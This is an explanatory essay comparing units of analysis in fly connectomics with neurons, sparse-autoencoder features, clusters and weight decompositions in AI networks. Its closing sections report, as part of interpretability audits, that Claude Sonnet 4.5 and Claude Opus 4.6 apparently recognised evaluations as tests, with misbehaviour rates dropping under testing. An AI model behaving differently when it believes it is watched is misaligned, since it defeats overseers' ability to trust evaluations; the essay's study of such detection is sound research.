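Neurons in a hemilineage usually release the same fast-acting transmitter, and many have related shapes and functions, so hemilineages could be a convenient level between the whole brain and its thousands of cell types. Schlegel and colleagues split the hemilineages by shape into 528 groups that recur on both sides of the brain. But neurons with the same origin need not connect to each other or share partners, so a hemilineage label leaves out even more of the wiring than a cell type does.

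## What are the candidate units in an AI network, and how is each one found?

The candidate units in an AI network are its neurons, features extracted from the neurons' activity, and clusters found by running a clustering algorithm over neurons or features. Unlike the neurons, which are already part of the network, features and clusters depend on researchers' choices, much as cell types and communities do in the fly.

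Some of the fly researchers' problems don't arise with artificial networks. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight (the numbers that make up its wiring) exactly, record all the activity on any input, and delete any part to see what changes. But very few weights in an ordinary network are zero, so almost every neuron in one layer influences almost every neuron in the next, whereas the fly's graph is very sparse.

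### Neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Most of the research below concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total that later layers take as input. "Neuron" usually means a neuron in an MLP.

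Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why neurons are a natural first candidate. Rotating the numbers in the running total and adjusting the weights that read them to match would not change the network's behaviour, so no single number there is special. In an MLP, the simple function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out such a rotation and may encourage each neuron to represent one property of the input.

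Some neurons represent a single property, such as the neurons in image networks that detect curves. Single-property neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

### Superposition: three features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues propose that a network represents each property, or feature, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, which they call superposition.

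Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Two neurons, whose activations may be negative, have to represent red, green and blue. The three features get directions 120° apart:

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

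If several features are active, their directions add up. To read a feature back, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the two products, and apply ReLU.

| Features active at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red read back | Green read back | Blue read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
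| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron stands for a colour. The first becomes more active with red and less active with green or blue, so someone studying it alone would call it polysemantic.

The features also interfere with each other. Red alone gives a reading of −0.5 for green and for blue, which ReLU removes. When red and green are both active, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are active they cancel out, so white and black produce the same activations. If at most two features are active together, the two activations determine the colour, although this simple method can get the strengths wrong. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

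Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

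Recent work suggests that neurons are more usable than researchers had thought, although superposition would make them hard to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons often analysed the MLP's output, which already mixes the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues analysed the neurons' own activations, with a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, they needed about as few neurons as features to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

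### Features and sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design. An encoder converts a list of activations *x* into feature activations *f*, and a decoder converts these back into an approximation of *x*:

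$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices *W* and offsets *b* are what training adjusts. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training tries to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

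The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, since the autoencoder could otherwise leave every feature inactive. The second penalises feature activity, weighted by *λ*. Without it, the autoencoder could copy its input using a dense mixture of features that would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers often also fix the length of each column of *W*_dec so that training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

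The autoencoder returns unnamed directions, and researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They also choose the size of the dictionary, which affects how finely the features divide the input, much as the resolution setting affects how finely communities divide the fly connectome. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reconstruction error can't be used to separate two features that always occur together.

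### Tracing influence between features

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, so those features can stand in for the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the running total at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *a* stands for the feature activations at a layer, the predicted output at layer *ℓ* is

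$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, the team trained transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features.

The team then builds an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other on a single prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations. Hold both fixed.
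2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. Add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Draw an edge from each active feature *s* to each later feature *t* that it affects, with the strength $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$. This is the activation of *s* times the weight of all the direct paths from *s* to *t*.
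4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

The tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs are also nodes. The last step typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features active on "Digital" and "Analytics" influence features that promote "DA", and these influence features that promote "DAG". When the team suppressed the features for either word in the original model, the "DA" features weakened, as predicted from the graph. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how that model names the capital of the state that contains a given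 city.

Holding attention fixed has a cost. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

An attribution graph also differs from a connectome because its edges are specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried using weights that are the same for every prompt, which would be closer to a wiring diagram. But two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together, so the connection never affects the output. They reduced this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. The resulting graph therefore depends on the texts used to measure activity as well as on the network.

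### Supernodes, a kind of typing by hand

Three features in the acronym example respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features influence the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into a "supernode". They do this grouping by hand, choosing features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges.

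The last criterion is close to how researchers sort fly neurons into cell types by their connections, but a supernode only has to be valid for one prompt. For example, in a graph of how the model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The team also generally wants the members of a supernode to promote each other, which is required of fly communities but not of cell types.

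Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' directions or the graph's edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Later work relies more on what features respond to. The method in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives descriptions of the features to a language model, which sorts them into supernodes. In 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, it found a group for the unstated intermediate step. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that groups features by how they respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time.

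A group of features that holds across many prompts would be a closer counterpart to a cell type. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) proposes finding such groups by simplifying many circuits into supernodes, then clustering the features that often end up in the same supernode. One resulting group contains features that detect repeated text.

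### Clusters in the weights

Researchers can also treat the weights as a graph and search it directly. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node and used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge, ignoring direction. They then looked for a partition with a low normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

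The numerator is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster *X_i*. The denominator is the total connection weight of the cluster's neurons, counted the same way as for modularity. In the toy fly circuit, no connections leave a column, so grouping by column gives an n-cut of 0. Every connection joins neurons of different types, so grouping by type gives 3, the highest possible value for three groups. As with modularity, dense groups score better than cell types on the n-cut.

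To find a good partition, Filan and colleagues used a form of spectral clustering that places strongly connected neurons close together, and set the number of clusters at 12. The n-cut does not correct for chance, so they compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

They applied the method mainly to small networks that classify images, and trained networks usually had clearer clusters than untrained ones. One experiment tested whether clusters come from separate computations. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version of the task, the digits matched. In the other, the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could help for some neurons to process the left half and others the right. Compared with shuffled networks, the networks that added digits had clearer clusters, although their n-cuts were not lower overall.

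In a layered network, neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other, so a densely connected cluster has to span several layers. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) argued in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* that this makes ordinary community detection unsuitable. They instead grouped the neurons in each layer by their patterns of connections to the layers before and after. They call these groups communities, but the groups are much closer to cell types.

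But their method compares connections to individual neurons, while the fly method compares connections to types of neuron, so nothing in their method would group the toy circuit's four A neurons together.

### Clusters in the activity

More recent work often links neurons or features that are active together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes such a method for the features of a sparse autoencoder. It records which features are active on each sample of text, then scores each pair from 0 to 1 by how much information one feature's activity gives about the other's. It keeps the highest-scoring 1% of pairs as edges and groups the features in the resulting graph with Leiden, a successor to the Louvain program used on FlyWire. This gave 814 clusters with at least four features each.

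*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applies a similar method to Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. It reports 141 clusters across 18 layers, and these contain at least 96% of the active features in every layer.

The search is for dense groups, as in the fly, but here an edge means that two features are active at the same time. Such features need not influence each other or have similar roles. If light reached each column of the toy circuit at a different time, clustering by activity would group the neurons by column and separate the four A neurons.

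Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, try to exclude activity that doesn't affect the output. They study Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons:

1. For each of about ten million prompts, estimate how much each neuron affects the predicted token, by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
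2. Link two neurons if they make this list together much more often than their separate frequencies predict.
3. Search the graph with Leiden at six resolutions and pool the results, keeping clusters of up to 128 neurons.

The team then tests each cluster on new prompts by deleting its neurons, and separately by deleting the other MLP neurons in the same layers. One cluster has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Deleting them changed the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial".

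Removing any single neuron from this cluster made almost no difference, because the others could compensate. Its members therefore do similar work, as neurons of a cell type do, although the search linked them only because they were influential on the same prompts. In another cluster, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron sharply changed the predictions. Shilov and colleagues expect neurons to duplicate each other's effect in some clusters and to carry out successive steps in others, but the clustering alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

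### Training a network to have clusters

Because researchers build AI networks, they can also encourage clusters during training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that favours a low n-cut, which produced clearer clusters in a small network with little loss of accuracy. They also tried giving each neuron a random tag before training, strengthening the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakening the rest.

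Another method, from Liu and colleagues, penalises long connections between artificial neurons. Real brains face a similar constraint because long connections use more resources. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to networks that learn to make decisions by trial and error, then extracts the resulting clusters and examines what each one does.

### Splitting the weights

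Features divide up a network's activations, but the weights do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction in the input and writes a single direction in the output. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

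The input (1, 1) uses only the first subcomponent, because the second gives zero, and the input (1, −1) uses only the second. If we had split the matrix by rows, with one row for each neuron, both inputs would have needed both parts. The two subcomponents also share every weight, so sorting whole weights into groups could not have found them.

A matrix can be split into subcomponents in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. For every input, a small network estimates the importance *g* of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, so less important subcomponents may shrink more. Training penalises high importance, changes in the network's output, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

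The 2025 tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the team already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They also replaced some of the random reductions with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, which makes it harder to mistake an important subcomponent for an unimportant one. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The method works on attention as well as MLPs, and many of the attention subcomponents span several heads, the parallel units into which designers divide attention.

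A mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different matrices, so researchers again have to decide whether and how to group them. The right groups were obvious in the toy networks. For the language model, the team wrote a clustering program but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

### Training neurons to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) change the network so that its neurons are easier to use as units. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

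The team trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and its circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

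*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

The main drawback is that researchers have to train a weight-sparse network from scratch, which takes far more compute than training an ordinary network of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. As a partial remedy, they train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between the two, so that the sparse model's neurons can help explain the ordinary model. These results are preliminary.

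## How do neurons, features and clusters fare on the tests applied to fly cell types?

None of these units does as well as the best fly cell types on all four tests. Few neurons reappear when researchers retrain a language model from a different random start. Features reappear more often, but mainly when researchers keep the same model and retrain only the autoencoder. All three units do better on prediction and intervention, which are far easier in an AI network than in a fly.

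### Neurons in a second network

The nearest counterpart to a second fly is a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a neuron's place in the layer doesn't indicate its role. Fly neurons have positions and shapes that recur from one fly to the next, and Schlegel and colleagues used both to match neurons between flies.

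Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched neurons by their activity instead. They ran 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and correlated each neuron in one version with every neuron in the other four. The best of thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big)$$

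*M* is the set of other models, and *ρ* is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*. The baseline *ρ̄* is the same correlation with neuron *j* replaced by a random mixture of neurons from one layer. A neuron scores zero if the mixtures match it as well as any single neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% in the small GPT-2 met this threshold. They acknowledge that no threshold is principled, and a laxer one would give a higher figure.

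The neurons that recur seem to be unusually good units. Most have a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter, to the token after a comma, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of these universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Deleting them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

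The test is strict because it looks for a single matching neuron. If two neurons in the second model split a function that one neuron performs in the first, neither may correlate strongly with that neuron. This could easily happen between networks of different sizes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes training versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

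### Retraining only the autoencoder

Researchers can also test features by training two autoencoders on the same model. This is more like asking two analysts to sort the neurons of one fly than comparing two flies.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They then paired the features one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

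Only 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one autoencoder. With nine, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and similar words in legal language, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short linking words. So being easy to interpret is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

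How many features recur also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Older autoencoders that used ReLU were more stable, and earlier researchers who used smaller dictionaries reported that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time. Many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

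| Unit | What changed between runs | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 medium | The language model | 1.3% |
| Neurons, GPT-2 small | The language model | 4.2% |
| Features, Llama 3 8B | Only the autoencoder | 30% |
| Features, Pythia 160M | Only the autoencoder | 42% |
| Features, GPT-2 | Only the autoencoder | 75% on average |

A model's neurons are fixed once it is trained, so they would score 100% on a test that leaves the model unchanged. The table therefore doesn't show that features are more reproducible than neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues note that researchers have matched some features between different language models. But a feature that doesn't recur on one model is unlikely to recur on two, so the lower three figures are probably close to an upper limit for what the same methods would find across models. Clusters seem to have no comparable figure, either within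 one model or across models.

### What happens to the unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features matter. They removed some stable features from an autoencoder's reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions when the model used that reconstruction.

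Descriptions of unstable features mention substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

As a group, the unstable features occupy nearly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Suppose one autoencoder describes a four-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another uses (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the same region, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so all four features would count as missing.

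Something similar happened with the hemibrain's types. Nearly all the neurons had counterparts in FlyWire, but many of the boundaries between types did not.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a similar remedy. They pooled the features of many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Some of the chosen features drifted towards less stable directions when training continued, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

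Schlegel and colleagues similarly kept only groups that were consistent across three hemispheres, but the autoencoders were all trained on one model. Other researchers have tried anchoring features to patterns in the data, or training the autoencoder on text that the language model generated. Features found with any of these methods still need to be checked in a second model.

### Do larger dictionaries find new features or split old ones?

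Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether autoencoders find a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so they contained information it had missed. Others could only replace features in the smaller dictionary that behaved similarly.

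They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many features were combinations of others, as a feature for French cheese might combine one for France with one for cheese. So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the features in the larger ones can often be split further.

Fly researchers face a milder version of this problem. A partition into types includes every neuron, so splitting a type adds no neurons that the coarser partition missed. Fine types also fit inside coarse ones, at least when both come from the same clustering tree. But a feature can be a mixture of several others, so enlarging a dictionary doesn't simply split each feature into finer ones.

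Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for different units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Guo and colleagues give similar advice about the resolution of communities. A less arbitrary option, borrowed from work on fly cell types, may be to enlarge the dictionary only while the added features keep reappearing in other runs. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, which suggests that this rule would limit dictionary size. The limit would be specific to one kind of autoencoder, since the overlap depends on the design.

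### How much of the network do the units describe?

A list of features is a compact description only if it preserves what the model does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers requires inserting several autoencoders, which may worsen the predictions further.

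This rough estimate comes from a forum comment and concerns the autoencoders of 2024, but its main point about measurement still holds. Researchers often report the rise in prediction error, and a small rise can mean a large loss of ability, because good models need much more computing power for each further improvement.

Neurons have an advantage here, since a complete list of them reproduces the model exactly, but there are very many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. According to a summary by testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's argument, though, even 2.9% could represent a good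 deal of computing power. The neurons that matter also change with the input, so sparsity shortens a description of how the network processes one prompt much more than a description of the whole network.

Even with perfect features, the connections would be hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can have large weights between them, as Ameisen and colleagues found. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that such weights can arise because the model's running total has far fewer dimensions than there are features. These weights are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

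Fly researchers can remove many false connections by ignoring those with fewer than five synapses. A similar threshold wouldn't work for features, because interference can create strong false connections. Turner and colleagues instead measure how much each connection affects the output of a one-layer model, and whether the effect helps.

### Predicting what a unit does

Until recently, most researchers would have ranked features well above neurons on prediction. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

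Tigges and colleagues add that short written descriptions can predict when neurons will be active. The figures of 1.7% and 90% come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job. But the change is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Cammarata attributes it to better tools and to modern models that are easier to interpret.

One improvement is to look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it, as fly researchers do by counting both inputs and outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but both times the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a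 neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This weakens the case that neurons are too mixed to interpret, but it doesn't mean that a single neuron is responsible for each fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so each could be interpreted even though the fact was spread across them.

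### What happens when researchers delete a group

If single neurons can compensate for each other, a group may be a better unit for experiments. In 2021, Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to group neurons by a network's weights or by correlations in its activity. Deleting some of these clusters did more damage than deleting random groups of neurons, even when the clustering used only the weights.

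The random groups are essential to this test, because deleting enough neurons will damage any network. Fly communities have had no such test.

Deleting a group of neurons together can also reveal more than deleting them individually. An experimenter who deleted the neurons in Shilov and colleagues' "an" cluster one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The same could happen in a fly if two cell types can substitute for each other.

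Researchers can also build the groups into a network during training. In July 2026, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog a training method that isolates knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses in particular modules of a language model. Developers can then switch a module off to control what the model knows. The training designs these modules to be easy to manipulate, so they aren't evidence that ordinary networks contain similar ones.

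Ease of access, the fourth test, strongly favours types in the fly. It does little to separate the candidates in an AI network, because a researcher can delete one neuron, a feature direction or a scattered cluster with about the same effort. The more important test there is whether the deletion has the effect the researcher predicted.

### A fly cell type and a feature map

The closest correspondence between the two fields is the comparison that Matsliah and colleagues draw between the optic lobe and a convolutional network. They consider it about as literal as one could expect from a living system. The computation that such a network repeats across an image is a small set of weights called a filter. The activation of filter *k* at position *p* is

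$$a_k(p) = f\Big(\sum_c \sum_\delta w_{kc}(\delta)\,a_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where *c* runs over the filters of the previous layer and *δ* over nearby positions. The weights depend on the two filters and the distance between the positions, but not on *p* itself. The activations of one filter at all positions form its feature map.

In the fly, about 800 L1 neurons, one for each column, connect to about 800 Mi1 neurons. Matsliah and colleagues compare the activity of all the neurons of one type to a feature map, so the type corresponds to the filter.

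The designer of a convolutional network knows its types from the start. A layer with 64 filters and 800 positions has 51,200 activations, but the computer stores only 64 sets of weights. If the toy circuit were such a network, its file would contain A, B and C and the two connections between them. The twelve neurons would appear only when the network ran, already sorted by type.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each MLP neuron similarly uses the same weights at every token. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B therefore has 1,000 copies that differ only in their input, which together produce about 459 million activations.

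A neuron in an AI network therefore corresponds more closely to a fly cell type than to a single fly neuron. In the optic lobe, researchers reduced the number of units 170-fold by finding repeated copies, and AI networks are already reduced in this way. Grouping their neurons further is more like sorting fly types into subsystems. The figures of Gurnee and colleagues are therefore best compared with the share of fly types that recur, which was about two thirds for the hemibrain, though the two tests use very different standards for a match.

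The correspondence has limits even in the optic lobe. Tm9 neurons differ in their inputs and responses, whereas copies of a filter are identical. Some fly cell types cover only part of the visual field, especially in later stages of processing, though computer vision networks also often don't have to treat all positions alike in their later stages. Training sets an artificial network's weights, but visual experience seems to contribute little to the fly's wiring, since flies raised in darkness develop nearly normal vision.

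The comparison mostly fails in the central brain, because a typical type has only one neuron on each side, too few to form a feature map. Researchers studying this region face much the same problem as those studying AI neurons. They have thousands of distinct units and can learn which ones are reliable only by comparing whole networks.

### No anatomy, but complete access

Fly researchers can check a grouping against evidence that wasn't used to make it. Cells assigned to a type by their connections may also share a shape, a developmental origin or a pattern of gene expression. AI neurons have none of these, and researchers often check instead whether a language model can write a convincing description of a feature. But Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised language model also produce features with plausible descriptions. A convincing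 description may therefore be weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

Complete access to the network partly makes up for this, because experiments are cheap and quick, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. Researchers can also produce as many repetitions as they can afford. Gerasimov and colleagues had 96 autoencoders to compare, while fly researchers have whole-brain maps of only a few animals. Gerasimov's team could also plant known features in artificial data and see which ones the autoencoders recovered, which nobody can do with a fly.

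So the two fields have reason to weight the tests differently. Fly researchers rely heavily on whether a cell type recurs in another brain, because experiments are slow. In AI networks, a unit that doesn't recur may still be useful if researchers can show what it does in the one model they care about.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some AI researchers have moved away from looking for a complete set of units. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Fly researchers do roughly the same when they list the cell types and the connections between them. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models "at different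 levels of abstraction".

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to make it less aware that it was being tested. They could do this by finding one relevant property of the model, without explaining the rest.

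Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Developers also have to investigate incidents that have already happened. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, but the urgency of the other work would have been a good reason to change course even if the search for units had been going better. So the change is only weak evidence that no single right unit exists.

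*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that does not use a list of units. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

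Two such systems could describe the same activation in different words and both be right, so a recurrence test would have to compare meanings instead of matching units one to one. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

Researchers are still searching for a basic unit alongside this work. Shone and Dunlap published their case for neurons on Anthropic's blog ten days before Lindsey's update, and Goodfire's researchers had made theirs earlier in the autumn.
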